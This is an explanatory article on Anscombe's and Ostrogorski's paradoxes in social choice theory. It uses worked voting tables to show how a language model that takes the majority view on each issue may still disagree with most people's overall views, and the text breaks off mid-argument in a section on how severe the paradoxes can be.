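# Anscombe's and Ostrogorski's Paradoxes for an AI Model That Takes the Majority View on Every Issue

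## What does it mean for a model to take the majority view on every issue?

Anscombe's paradox and Ostrogorski's paradox are results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's opinions into one decision. Both concern a group that settles several yes-or-no questions by taking the majority's answer to each. Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is that most members of the group may disagree with most of the resulting answers. Ostrogorski's paradox is that most members may prefer some other list of answers, taken as a whole.

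The paradoxes bear on AI because a developer could build a language model that follows the same rule, answering each contested question as most people in some population would. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, introduce the rule with a story about a good queen. She puts yes-or-no questions to her citizens, follows the majority on each one, and does not mind if some citizens dislike the resulting policy, so long as they are a minority. A language model that followed the rule would be in nearly the same position as the queen. Whether any existing model does so is an empirical question, but Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came close. It picked the winning side in 97.9% of 48 Swiss referenda, perhaps partly because its training data contained the results.

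### Profiles, majorities and agreement

An *issue* is a question with two possible answers, Yes or No. An *answer profile* is a person's or model's list of answers, one for each issue. Here are five invented people and three issues.

| | Should assisted dying be legal? | Should voting be compulsory? | Should the voting age be 16? | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | 3/3 |
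| Ben | Yes | No | No | 2/3 |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/3 |
| Dev | No | No | Yes | 2/3 |
| Eva | No | Yes | No | 0/3 |
| **Majority profile** | Yes (3 of 5) | No (3 of 5) | Yes (3 of 5) | |

The *majority profile* (called the issue-wise majority in the technical literature) consists of the majority's answer on each issue, which here gives Yes, No, Yes. In this example it matches Ana's profile, but in general there may be nobody who holds it. A model takes the majority view on every issue if its answer profile is the majority profile.

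A person's *agreement share* with a profile is the fraction of issues on which the two match. The last column of the table gives this share for the majority profile. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer instead count the issues on which two profiles differ, which is called the Hamming distance. If there are *t* issues and the distance is *d*, the agreement share is 1 − *d*/*t*.

The *average majority*, M for short, describes how lopsided opinion is across the whole list of issues. Write *m*₁ for the fraction of the population on the larger side of the first issue, *m*₂ for the second, and so on. Then

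M = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₜ) / *t*.

In the table each majority is 3/5, so M is 0.6. The mean of the five agreement shares is also 0.6, because both equal the fraction of the fifteen answers that match the majority profile, which is 9/15. Counting the nine matches by column gives the average majority, and by row the mean agreement share.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, call the fraction of matching answers a profile's "absolute representativeness". No profile scores higher on this measure than the majority profile, because the majority's answer matches the most people on each issue. If the model switched its answer on compulsory voting to Yes, it would gain matches with Chloe and Eva on that issue but lose those with Ana, Ben and Dev, and the total would fall from nine to eight.

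Another measure counts people instead of answers. A profile has *majority support* when more people agree with it on over half the issues than disagree with it on over half. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each agree with the majority profile on at least two of the three issues, and only Eva does not. The profile therefore has majority support, by four to one, and there is no paradox in this population.

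Examples in the literature usually show a majority for Yes on every issue. They still cover the general case, because an issue with a majority for No can be reworded to give a majority for Yes. If the question is whether voting should stay voluntary, instead of whether it should be compulsory, the three people who answered No now answer Yes. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer reword issues in this way, assuming that people reverse their answer when the question is reversed. That is a fair assumption about consistent people, but perhaps a less safe one about survey respondents.

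### Ties

A person can agree with a profile on exactly half the issues only if the number of issues is even, so this can't happen with three. Authors differ in how they treat such ties.

When someone agrees with a profile on exactly half the issues, such as two of four, *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) counts that person as abstaining and requires supporters to outnumber opponents among the rest. Fritsch and Wattenhofer count the same person as a supporter and require support from at least half of the whole population. The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 97 agree with a profile on exactly half the issues, one agrees on more than half and two agree on less than half. The profile has 98 supporters under Fritsch and Wattenhofer's rule, but loses by two votes to one under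 the rule of Baharav and colleagues.

The definition of majority support given above follows Baharav and colleagues. One reason to prefer it is that Fritsch and Wattenhofer's rule can award support to both a profile and its *opposite profile*, which reverses every answer, because anyone who agrees with exactly half of a profile also agrees with exactly half of its opposite. Such people are not rare, since someone who answered ten questions by tossing a coin would match any given profile on exactly five about a quarter of the time.

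An issue can also split the population evenly if the number of people is even. Baharav and colleagues then treat both Yes and No as majority answers, so the population has more than one majority profile, and they count a paradox as occurring if it occurs for any of them. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer pick Yes. Exact splits are rare in a population of millions, so this second convention matters much less in practice than the one about people. Neither kind of tie can occur if the number of people and the number of issues are both odd.

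### What the set-up assumes

The assumption that each issue has only two answers is the one furthest from real opinion data. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compares language models with the American public using multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. With three or more answers, the most popular one may fall short of a majority. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from 131 countries. Counting each question in each country as one case, they found that in 56.8% of cases no answer drew more than 60% of respondents. Because 60% is a higher bar than a bare majority, this figure overstates how often a majority is missing. But in one case they describe, the leading answer drew only 30%, so there was no majority view for a model to take. The restriction to Yes and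 No avoids this problem, as does the assumption, which Fritsch and Wattenhofer state explicitly, that everybody has an opinion on every issue.

The issues also count equally. Ben disagrees with the majority profile about the voting age, and this lowers his agreement share by a third however much he cares about the issue. People care about some issues more than others, so Baharav and colleagues later weight the issues, but the paradoxes arise even without weights.

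The issues are also logically independent, meaning that every combination of Yes and No is a coherent set of opinions. "Is all killing wrong?" and "Is capital punishment wrong?" are not independent, since nobody can consistently answer Yes to the first and No to the second. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer leave such linked questions to the neighbouring field of judgement aggregation. Answers to logically independent questions can still be correlated. For example, people who want a lower voting age may also tend to want compulsory voting.

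Finally, the population must be fixed and named, because a majority is always a majority of some group. If the population in the table consisted of Ben, Dev and Eva alone, the majority profile would be No, No, No, and a model built for all five people would give the wrong answer for them on two of the three issues. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* names the United States as a whole and 60 demographic groups within it as its populations. The choice is much harder for a general-purpose model with users everywhere, and the developer cannot settle it by polling.

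### Other things a model could do with disagreement

A model that always gives the majority's answer is easy to confuse with other models that reflect public opinion. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three ways for a model to be "pluralistic", meaning that it reflects people's differing values rather than a single averaged set. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) used the same distinctions to survey 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They illustrate the distinctions with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their hypothetical population, 50% want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep access as it is.

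A model with *Overton pluralism* describes every position that has a reasonable claim to be heard. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If a user asks about the streets, the model describes broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change, and lets the user choose.

Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives one position in each reply, but over many replies it gives each position as often as people in the population hold it, so half of its replies favour broad expansion and a fifth favour no change.

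*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to follow a perspective that somebody has specified. If the model is told to put people with limited mobility first, it answers the question about the streets from that standpoint and keeps to it.

The majority-taking model does none of this. Someone must first cut the question down to two answers, say by asking whether the city should expand car-free streets at all. Yes then has 80% of the population behind it, and the model answers Yes every time. The exemptions that 30% of people wanted have dropped out, and the 20% who want no change never meet their own answer. (One could get such a model by steering: instruct a steerable model to answer as most people in a given country would. But the rule it then follows is still the majority rule, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that a population, unlike a single ethical theory, may leave room for disagreement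 about which answer is faithful to it.)

The distributional model is the one people are most likely to mistake for a majority-taking model, since both start from the same poll. If 80% of people answer Yes, a model that always answers Yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A distributional model, which answers Yes in 80% of its replies and No in the other 20%, agrees with that person only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So always siding with the majority is the better policy if the aim is to match as many individual opinions as possible.

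In practice, a model meant for one of these jobs may do something closer to the other. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model told to reproduce a given spread of answers gave the same answer in over 94% of calls for each target that required a spread. Wu, Chen and colleagues use the term "majority-default collapse" for a model's concentration on one answer where people hold several. By their definition, that answer need not be the majority's, so a collapsed model doesn't necessarily take the majority view.

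Each of the pluralistic designs has drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues note that an Overton model needs somebody to decide which positions are reasonable, and may make fringe views seem as well supported as mainstream ones. A distributional model would give harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and its randomness is a problem when a developer needs tight control over its behaviour. A steerable model leaves open which perspectives it should follow. A developer who wants one short, predictable answer to each question therefore has some reason to choose the majority's.

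Wu and Bodhwani object that giving one broadly acceptable answer is not the same as representing the range of people's preferences and how common each is. This objection is reasonable, but it is separate from the paradoxes because it applies to a single question as much as to a hundred. The paradoxes require several issues, since on a single question most people agree with the majority's answer by definition. They would concern even someone who thinks a model should give only one answer per issue.

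### The claim that such a model represents people

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) reports that much of the literature on AI representation treats models as delegates, whose success depends on how accurately they reflect how people would vote. In industry, OpenAI made a similar comparison for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked possible replies to a handful of prompts, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agree with the Spec. It acknowledged, among other limits, that participants had judged behaviours in isolation and that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone.

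The claim to be tested is that a model represents the population if it matches the majority on every issue, which is simpler and stronger than OpenAI's claim. There is a real case for it, since no other set of answers agrees with more of the population's individual answers, and four out of five people in the table above agree with most of the model's answers. But the model takes its answers from the table's columns, one issue at a time, whereas a person who wants to know whether it represents her will compare its answers with her own row, across all the issues.

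## How can most people disagree with most of the majority's answers?

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each found that the majority profile matched most of their answers. In another population, most people could find that their population's majority profile matched fewer than half of their answers, even though every issue again split three to two.

### The five-person example

The usual illustration needs only five people and three issues. Baharav and colleagues give it as follows, with +1 for Yes and −1 for No.

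| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| **Majority profile** | Yes (3 of 5) | Yes (3 of 5) | Yes (3 of 5) | |

Each column contains three Yeses and two Noes, so the majority profile is Yes, Yes, Yes. But Persons 1, 2 and 3 each answer No on two of the three issues. Three of the five people therefore disagree with most of the majority's answers, which is Anscombe's paradox.

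The opposite profile, No, No, No, would beat the majority's answers by three to two in a vote between them. Persons 1, 2 and 3 would vote for it because each matches it on two issues, while Persons 4 and 5 match it on none. It would win even though it consists of the minority's answer on every issue and nobody in the group holds it.

Baharav and colleagues point out that this could cause trouble in practice. After the group has settled the three issues, someone on the losing side could call a final vote between the whole outcome and its opposite, and a majority could overturn everything at once. Persons 4 and 5 could then reopen the issues one at a time, and Yes would win each again by three to two.

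### Three different majorities

*Complexities of Majority Voting* observes that people often talk about "the majority" as if it were a single identifiable group. That may be reasonable for, say, an ethnic or religious majority, but it is misleading when majorities form issue by issue. In the example, a different majority carries each issue: Persons 1, 4 and 5 carry the first, Persons 2, 4 and 5 the second, and Persons 3, 4 and 5 the third.

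Only Persons 4 and 5 belong to all three majorities, so the majority profile is exactly the view of a united 40% of the population. These two need a third vote to win each issue, and a different person supplies it each time. The other 60% are divided, and any two of them give the same answer on only one issue.

A household puzzle in Plus Magazine's *Relationships* (2004) shows more clearly what the united pair contributes. Ali, Bob and Carla are deciding whether to decorate the house, tidy the garden and buy a TV. Each says No to a different one of these and Yes to the other two. Yes wins every vote by two to one, so each person gets their way on two questions out of three. Then Dell and Tracy join the vote and say No to everything. No now wins every vote by three to two, so Ali, Bob and Carla each lose on two questions out of three, though none of them has changed an answer. Dell and Tracy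 win every vote because one of the original three also said No on each question.

The household is the five-person example with Yes and No swapped. *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe* (Mbih and Valeu, 2016) gives another variant, in which the majority's answers are Yes, No, Yes and two people again give exactly those answers.

The paradox can occur even when the majority profile matches as many answers as usual. Nine of the fifteen answers in the table match it, the same number as in the population of Ana and her neighbours, but the matches are distributed differently. The five people in that population had 3, 2, 2, 2 and 0 matches, whereas the five here have 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. A person needs two matches out of three to agree with most of the profile, so Persons 1, 2 and 3 each have one too few, while Persons 4 and 5 each have one more than they need.

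The paradox always involves some unevenness of this kind. At least half the population agrees with the majority's answer on each issue, so at least half of all the answers match the majority profile. If most people match it on less than half the issues, the rest must match it on more than half, on average, to make up the shortfall. In larger populations, there may still be nobody who matches it on every issue.

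Two facts count in favour of Yes, Yes, Yes. It matches nine of the group's answers, while its opposite matches six, and it is the most common complete view, held by two people when no other is held by more than one. Even so, Persons 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of its three answers.

### Anscombe's argument

Anscombe presented the idea in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will (1976)*, published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. Mbih and Valeu explain that a voter is "frustrated" on a motion if the collective decision goes against her vote. So the majority's will can be fulfilled on every motion while most voters are frustrated on most motions.

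Her wider subject was what justifies majority rule. Gornahoor's *Majority Rule*, a partisan blog post, quotes several passages in which she considers possible answers. One is that majorities decide wisely. Anscombe replies that they can make "stupid" decisions, by which she means that the people who wanted the decision would rather not have its results. Wisdom therefore can't be what makes a majority decision superior. Another answer is that taking part in the decision is valuable in itself, a theory that she calls "mystical", according to the post. A more down-to-earth answer is that majority rule is fair. If the passengers on a bus have to choose one destination, it seems fair to go where most of them want to go.

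The paradox is most troublesome for this appeal to fairness. Suppose the five people in the table take a bus trip on each of three days, voting each morning between the coast (Yes) and the hills (No). The bus goes to the coast every day, although three of the passengers each wanted the hills on two of the three days. If one trip to the coast is fair because it takes more passengers where they want to go, that reason doesn't make the three trips fair as a whole. One could reply that they were fair anyway because everyone had an equal vote each morning. The paradox doesn't refute this, but it shows that equal votes on each decision can leave most people disappointed most of the time.

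Anscombe also warned that a tyrant could damage the interests of any group "while truthfully claiming democratic support for his measures". The five-person example suggests how. A ruler with two loyal supporters proposes three measures, each of which benefits one of the other three people and harms the remaining two. Every measure passes by three to two, so the ruler can truthfully claim majority support for each, but three of the five people have been on the losing side for two of the three measures.

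In the paradox, most people are on the losing side of most issues. The more familiar complaint is that a permanent majority can oppress a minority. The blog post also quotes Anscombe's example of this, a university that gave its departments representation in proportion to their numbers. The large departments kept winning, and used their votes to expand themselves and to stop the small ones from growing, or even to shrink them.

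Philosophers and voting theorists later took up the idea. J. L. Gorman's *A problem in the justification of democracy* appeared in the same journal in 1978, and its title suggests the same concern with what makes democracy legitimate. Wagner's *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths* (1983) cited Anscombe and Gorman and used the result's current name. *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984) credited Anscombe with noticing the possibility first. The philosopher Michael Dummett also restated it in 1984, as a fact about a committee with fixed membership making a series of decisions.

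The names were not settled, however. Kelly (1989), in *The Ostrogorski Paradox*, gave a five-voter table with the same structure, in which a candidate who takes the minority's side on every issue beats one who takes the majority's. He called Anscombe's result "a related version, with a different interpretation". He also noted that she urged people to study the votes of the English Parliament in the early 18th century. Kelly found this curious, since real voting hardly ever provides enough information to tell whether a paradox occurred. That requires knowing how each person voted on every issue, not just the vote totals.

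### The exact statement

Anscombe's paradox occurs when more people disagree with the majority's answers on over half the issues than agree with them on over half. If the number of issues is odd, the people who mostly disagree must be over half the population.

*Laffond and Lainé (2011), in Unanimity and the Anscombe's paradox*, use the second of these conditions as their definition. Suppose there are *n* people and *t* issues, and let *d*ᵢ be the number of issues on which person *i* differs from the majority profile. The paradox then holds if

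(number of people with *d*ᵢ > *t*/2) > *n*/2.

In the five-person example, *t*/2 is 1.5 and *n*/2 is 2.5. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each have a *d* of 2, which is more than 1.5. Three people is more than 2.5, so the condition holds.

Laffond and Lainé then argue that the paradox holds if and only if most people would vote to reverse all of the majority's answers. On each issue, a person agrees with either the majority's answer or its opposite, so anyone who disagrees with the majority on most issues agrees with the opposite answers on most issues and would vote for the full reversal.

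They state this for any number of issues, but it is fully correct only when the number is odd. With seven people and six issues, for example, two people might agree with the majority profile on all six issues, two on three issues, and three on only two. Their answers can split four to three on every issue. In a vote between the majority profile and its opposite, the two people who agree with exactly half of each abstain, and the opposite profile wins by three to two. Yet only three of the seven people, less than half, disagree with most of the majority's answers. Baharav and colleagues would count this as a case of Anscombe's paradox, but Laffond and Lainé's definition excludes it.

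The paradox can occur even when everyone's opinions are coherent and the majority's answers are too. In the five-person example, the issues are logically independent, so any combination of answers is coherent, including the majority's Yes, Yes, Yes, which two people hold. This distinguishes the paradox from the *discursive dilemma*, a related problem that Baharav and colleagues mention, in which majorities on logically linked questions give answers that contradict one another. For example, two judges out of three may believe that a contract existed, and two out of three that the defendant broke whatever was agreed, while only one believes both. The majority then accepts each claim but rejects their combination.

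The paradox arises even though the votes are counted correctly, as anyone can check from the table, and everyone answers sincerely. Nobody could do better by changing only her own answers. Person 1, for instance, loses on the second and third issues, but she is already voting No on both. Voting strategically would help most of the group if they could coordinate. Suppose Persons 1, 2 and 3 agree to vote No on everything, so that each gives up the one issue on which she wanted a Yes. No then wins all three votes by three to two, and each of them gets the result she wants on two issues instead of one.

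### Five users and a model

The same example works for a language model. Suppose a developer asks five users whether assisted dying should be legal, whether voting should stay voluntary, and whether the voting age should be 16. Farid says Yes only to the first question, Grace only to the second and Hana only to the third. Ivan and Julia say Yes to all three. The developer builds a model that gives the majority's answer to each question, so it answers Yes to all three.

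On each question, the model agrees with three of the five users. If each user asked it one question at random, it would agree with them 60% of the time on average. But when the users discuss all three questions with the model, it agrees with Farid only on assisted dying, with Grace only on voluntary voting, and with Hana only on the voting age. It agrees with Ivan and Julia on all three. A model that answered No every time would agree with Farid, Grace and Hana twice as often.

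These are the questions that Ana and her neighbours answered, with the one about compulsory voting reversed. The answers in Ana's group also split three to two on every question, in the same direction, so a model built for them would take the same positions as the model built for Farid's group. Four of the five people in Ana's group agree with most of those positions, but only two of the five in Farid's group do.

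## Would most people choose the majority's answers as a package?

If Farid, Grace, Hana, Ivan and Julia had to choose between a model that answers Yes to all three questions and one that answers No to all three, the second would win three votes to two. In a *package vote* like this, each person compares two whole profiles and votes for the one that matches more of their own answers, or abstains if the two match equally many. A general election resembles a package vote because voters must accept or reject each party's list of positions as a whole. Ostrogorski's paradox comes from the study of elections.

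### Parties as packages

Moisei Ostrogorski, a political sociologist from the Russian Empire, was largely critical of British and American parties in his *Democracy and the Organization of Political Parties* (1902). According to Kimball's *Moisei Yakovlevich Ostrogorskii*, the book argued that party organisations held together people who had little in common, made loyalty the highest political virtue, and distorted public opinion instead of expressing it.

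Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, quotes a passage in which Ostrogorski complains that party programmes always mix up the great questions of the day. One voter chooses a party because of one measure and another because of a different one, so nobody can tell afterwards whether any particular measure had majority support.

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published Ostrogorski's paradox in 1976, the year of Anscombe's article. They named it after Ostrogorski, although he did not discover it. In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Drutman quotes them explaining that they chose the name because Ostrogorski's major work was about the "mischief" that comes of mixing issues together in one contest.

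In their example, a Red Party and a Black Party take opposite positions on three issues. The table shows which party each group of voters agrees with.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20%) | Red | Black | Black | Black |
| Group B (20%) | Black | Red | Black | Black |
| Group C (20%) | Black | Black | Red | Black |
| Group D (40%) | Red | Red | Red | Red |
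| **Majority** | Red (60%) | Red (60%) | Red (60%) | Black (60%) |

Groups A, B and C each agree with Black on two of the three issues, so they vote for it, and Black wins the election with 60%. But on each issue 60% of voters agree with Red. Nermuth compares the election with separate referendums on the three issues, where Black's position would lose every time.

This is the five-person example again, with Red for Yes, Black for No, and a fifth of the electorate in place of each person. *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses one such table to illustrate both paradoxes. In Anscombe's version, people vote on the issues and most of them dislike most of the results, while in Rae and Daudt's, they vote for parties and elect the one that would lose on every issue.

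Ostrogorski blamed the bundling of issues, and a natural remedy is to ask people about each issue separately. A model that takes the majority view on every issue already treats them separately, and would give Red's answers. This corrects the result if Black's victory distorts what voters want. But if the victory fairly expresses which package they prefer, the model has given most of them a package they would reject. The table is compatible with either description.

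Drutman thinks bundling helps the Republican Party in the United States. He took four topics (abortion, healthcare, immigration and the January 6th attack on the Capitol) on which the Democrats' position is more popular. When he bundled them, Democrats had the majority in 54% of the bundles and Republicans in 46%, which he says is much closer than separate votes on the policies would be. The party with the more popular positions still comes out ahead, so this isn't a case of the paradox. But it does suggest that bundling can shrink a lead, and that a party with unpopular positions may need only a little extra help to win.

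### The strict and broad paradoxes

Authors use the name "Ostrogorski's paradox" for three different things.

In the *strict paradox*, a party wins a package vote although it takes the minority's side on every issue. Rae and Daudt's table shows this paradox, and Kelly simulates it. The word "strict" comes from *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, which studies a "Strict Ostrogorski Paradox". If the party's rival takes the opposite position on every issue, the rival holds the majority profile. So the strict paradox occurs exactly when the majority profile loses a package vote to its opposite. Baharav and colleagues define Anscombe's paradox the same way, so on their definition the two paradoxes are the same.

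In the *broad paradox*, the majority profile loses a package vote to some other profile, not necessarily its opposite. Baharav and colleagues use the name Ostrogorski's paradox in this sense, as do Laffond and Lainé (2009). *Single-switch preferences and the Ostrogorski paradox* describes it as a conflict between settling each issue by majority and choosing between whole programmes by majority, with each voter preferring the programme closer to their own ideal. Every strict paradox is also a broad one, but not vice versa.

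A third definition explains why some authors insist that Anscombe's and Ostrogorski's paradoxes are different. Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, takes it from the psychologists Bezembinder and Van Acker. There are two ways to reduce a table of answers to a single Yes or No. We could find the majority's answer on each issue and take whichever answer wins more issues, or we could find each person's most common answer and take the majority of those. The five-person example gives Yes by the first method, because Yes wins all three issues, and No by the second, because three of the five people mostly say No. Bezembinder and Van Acker call a disagreement between the two methods an Ostrogorski effect.

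Nurmi points out that Anscombe's paradox can occur without this effect. He gives an example from Wagner in which the majority's answers are Yes, No, Yes, and three of the five people each disagree with two of those answers. Both methods give Yes. But if we reword the second question, his table becomes the five-person example, and the effect appears.

The effect can also occur without Anscombe's paradox. Suppose one person answers Yes, No, No; two answer No, Yes, No; and two answer Yes, Yes, No. The majority's answers are Yes, Yes, No, and everyone agrees with at least two of them. Yes wins on two of the three issues, yet three of the five people mostly answer No.

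*Complexities of Majority Voting* calls the two paradoxes logically independent. That is true if Ostrogorski's paradox means this effect, but false for both the strict and the broad paradox, because a majority profile that loses to its opposite loses to at least one profile. The effect makes sense when Yes means the same thing on every issue, such as "agrees with the Red Party". It makes much less sense for a model's answers to unrelated questions. For example, someone who says Yes to assisted dying and compulsory voting isn't more of a Yes person than someone who says Yes to assisted dying and voluntary voting.

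Nermuth shows that a different voting rule would not remove the conflict between the two methods. He considers rules that respect a unanimous opinion, treat everyone alike, and never drop an answer because it gained support. For questions with two answers, the only such rules whose result never depends on how we group the data are ones where any one person can force a particular answer, such as a rule that gives No whenever at least one person says No. Few people would want to settle public questions that way.

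### A profile that everyone mostly agrees with

If we add two issues to the five-person example and all five people say Yes to both, we get a broad paradox that isn't a strict one.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issue 4 | Issue 5 | Agreement with Yes on all five | Agreement with No, No, No, Yes, Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3/5 | 4/5 |
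| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5/5 | 2/5 |

The majority profile is Yes on every issue, and the average majority is 0.76. All five voters agree with at least three of the profile's five answers, so it would beat its opposite by five votes to none. Neither Anscombe's paradox nor the strict Ostrogorski paradox occurs.

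But the majority profile loses to No, No, No, Yes, Yes by three votes to two. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each match this rival on four issues and the majority profile on three, so they vote for the rival.

The two added issues don't affect this vote, because both profiles answer Yes to them. In any package vote, people compare the profiles only on the issues where they differ, which here are the three issues of the original example. On all three, the rival's answer is the opposite of the majority profile's.

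The same is true of any rival, because it gives the opposite answers on the issues where it differs from the majority profile, and everyone votes on those issues alone. So the broad paradox occurs exactly when Anscombe's paradox occurs on some selection of the issues. With five issues there are only 31 selections to check, but with twenty there are over a million. Baharav and colleagues prove that checking for a winning rival is computationally hard in general.

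There is some reason not to read too much into the majority profile's defeat in the table. The majority profile matches 19 of the 25 answers, while the rival matches 16. Switching to the rival gives three people one more match each, but Persons 4 and 5 lose three each and end up disagreeing with most of the rival's answers. Nobody disagrees with most of the majority's answers. The rival still wins because a package vote counts how many people prefer each profile, not how much better it suits them.

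The defeat still matters if the claim is that people would choose the majority's answers. Suppose that Farid and the other four users add two questions on which they all agree, and a developer offers them two versions of a model. The first gives the majority's answer to all five questions. The second differs only on the three questions that divide the users, where it gives the minority's answer. If the developer asks whether the first version agrees with them more often than not, all five users will say it does. But if the developer asks which version they would rather have, and they go by the number of matches, three of the five will pick the second.

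### Going round in a circle

Suppose the five people in the table adopt No, No, No, Yes, Yes in place of the majority profile. Person 4 then proposes to change the first answer back to Yes. This is again a package vote, but the two profiles differ on only one issue, so everyone votes for their own answer to it. Persons 1, 4 and 5 want Yes, so the proposal passes. Person 4 does the same with the second issue and then the third.

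| Answers now in force | Proposed replacement | In favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | No, No, No, Yes, Yes | Persons 1, 2, 3 | Passes 3–2 |
| No, No, No, Yes, Yes | Yes, No, No, Yes, Yes | Persons 1, 4, 5 | Passes 3–2 |
| Yes, No, No, Yes, Yes | Yes, Yes, No, Yes, Yes | Persons 2, 4, 5 | Passes 3–2 |
| Yes, Yes, No, Yes, Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | Persons 3, 4, 5 | Passes 3–2 |

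After four votes, each won by a majority, the group is back where it started, even though nobody changed their mind. Persons 1, 2 and 3 could now propose No, No, No, Yes, Yes again, and the cycle could repeat for as long as people were willing to keep voting.

This is a case of *Condorcet's paradox*, which dates from the late eighteenth century. Nurmi gives the standard illustration, with three equal groups of voters and three alternatives. From best to worst, one group ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no alternative beats the other two.

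Rae and Daudt noticed that their example leads to cycles once other parties can enter. Kelly describes a cycle with only three platforms. Red takes the majority's position on every issue and loses to Black, 60% to 40%. If Red then adopts Black's position on the first issue, the parties differ only on the second and third. Group D votes for Red, Group A votes for Black, and Groups B and C abstain because they agree with each party on one of those two issues. Red wins, 40% to 20%.

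Shelley (1984), in *Notes on Ostrogorski's paradox*, concludes that the majority party can avert the paradox by revising its positions, and Red's revision is a simple example. Oddly, Red wins by moving away from the majority's view. But its new platform is no safer than the old one, because another party could adopt the old platform and beat Red by 60% to 40%. The two platforms differ only on the first issue, on which Groups A and D side with the old one.

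Nurmi adds, again drawing on Bezembinder and Van Acker, that the cycles arise only when each person first compares the packages as wholes and the group then counts how many people prefer each. If we instead compare two packages by counting the issues on which each has the majority's answer, there can be no cycle. A package with five majority answers beats one with four, which beats one with three, and the majority profile always comes first. A defender of the majority-taking model could adopt this method, but it makes the majority profile the winner by definition, and a person who prefers the rival has no reason to accept it.

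### Why no other package does better

A *Condorcet winner* is a profile that loses no package vote against any other, which makes it the natural candidate for the package that people would choose over all the rest. When the majority profile loses a package vote, no other profile is a Condorcet winner either, so the model has no such profile whose answers it could give instead.

A profile that gives the minority's answer on at least one issue can't be a Condorcet winner. If we change one such answer to the majority's and leave the others as they are, the new profile beats the old one, because everyone votes on the changed issue alone and more people want the new answer. The majority profile is therefore the only possible Condorcet winner.

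Baharav and colleagues credit this observation to *Single-switch preferences and the Ostrogorski paradox*. With an odd number of people there is only one majority profile, so if it loses even one package vote, the population has no Condorcet winner. Whichever answers the model gave, there would be another package that more people preferred.

Kelly reached this conclusion for the strict paradox with three issues. He used a series of inequalities to show that each of the eight possible profiles loses to at least one other. He conjectured that the same would hold for larger odd numbers of issues. The argument about changing one answer proves that it holds for any number of issues.

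His longer method does show that, with three issues, the majority profile in a strict paradox loses only to its opposite and beats the other six profiles, while the opposite profile loses to all six. Black's win in Rae and Daudt's election therefore doesn't show that voters want its platform. A majority prefers it to Red's, but a majority would also prefer any of the other six platforms to Black's. Kelly also gives an example with 39 voters in which all eight profiles belong to one cycle.

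The majority profile keeps some advantages even when another profile beats it. Laffond and Lainé examine it by other standards, including membership of the *top cycle*, the set of profiles that can defeat every other profile directly or through a chain of victories. With an odd number of people, the majority profile always belongs to this set. We can reach any other profile from it by changing one answer at a time to the minority's, and each profile along the way beats the next. So even No, No, No, Yes, Yes, which beats the majority profile directly, loses to it through a chain of three votes.

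No profile can suit some people better than the majority profile without suiting someone else worse. If one did, it would match more of the population's answers in total, and no profile does that. Any rival that wins a package vote therefore makes somebody worse off, as the rival in the five-issue example did to Persons 4 and 5.

These are reasons for a developer not to discard the majority's answers as soon as a rival set beats them. If the five users vote to replace the majority-taking model with one that answers No, No, No, Yes, Yes, Ivan can then correctly point out that most of them would like the new model better if it changed its answer to any one of the first three questions.

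## When do the paradoxes occur, and how severe can they be?

Every vote in the five-person example splits 3 to 2. The paradoxes can also occur in large populations with clearer majorities, but not if the majorities are clear enough. The limit follows from a short counting argument.

### Counting disagreements

M is the fraction of all the population's answers that match the majority profile, so the fraction that don't match is 1 − M. Suppose that a share *a* of the people each disagree with the majority profile on at least a share *d* of the issues. Their mismatches alone make up at least *a* × *d* of all the answers, and this can't exceed the total. Therefore

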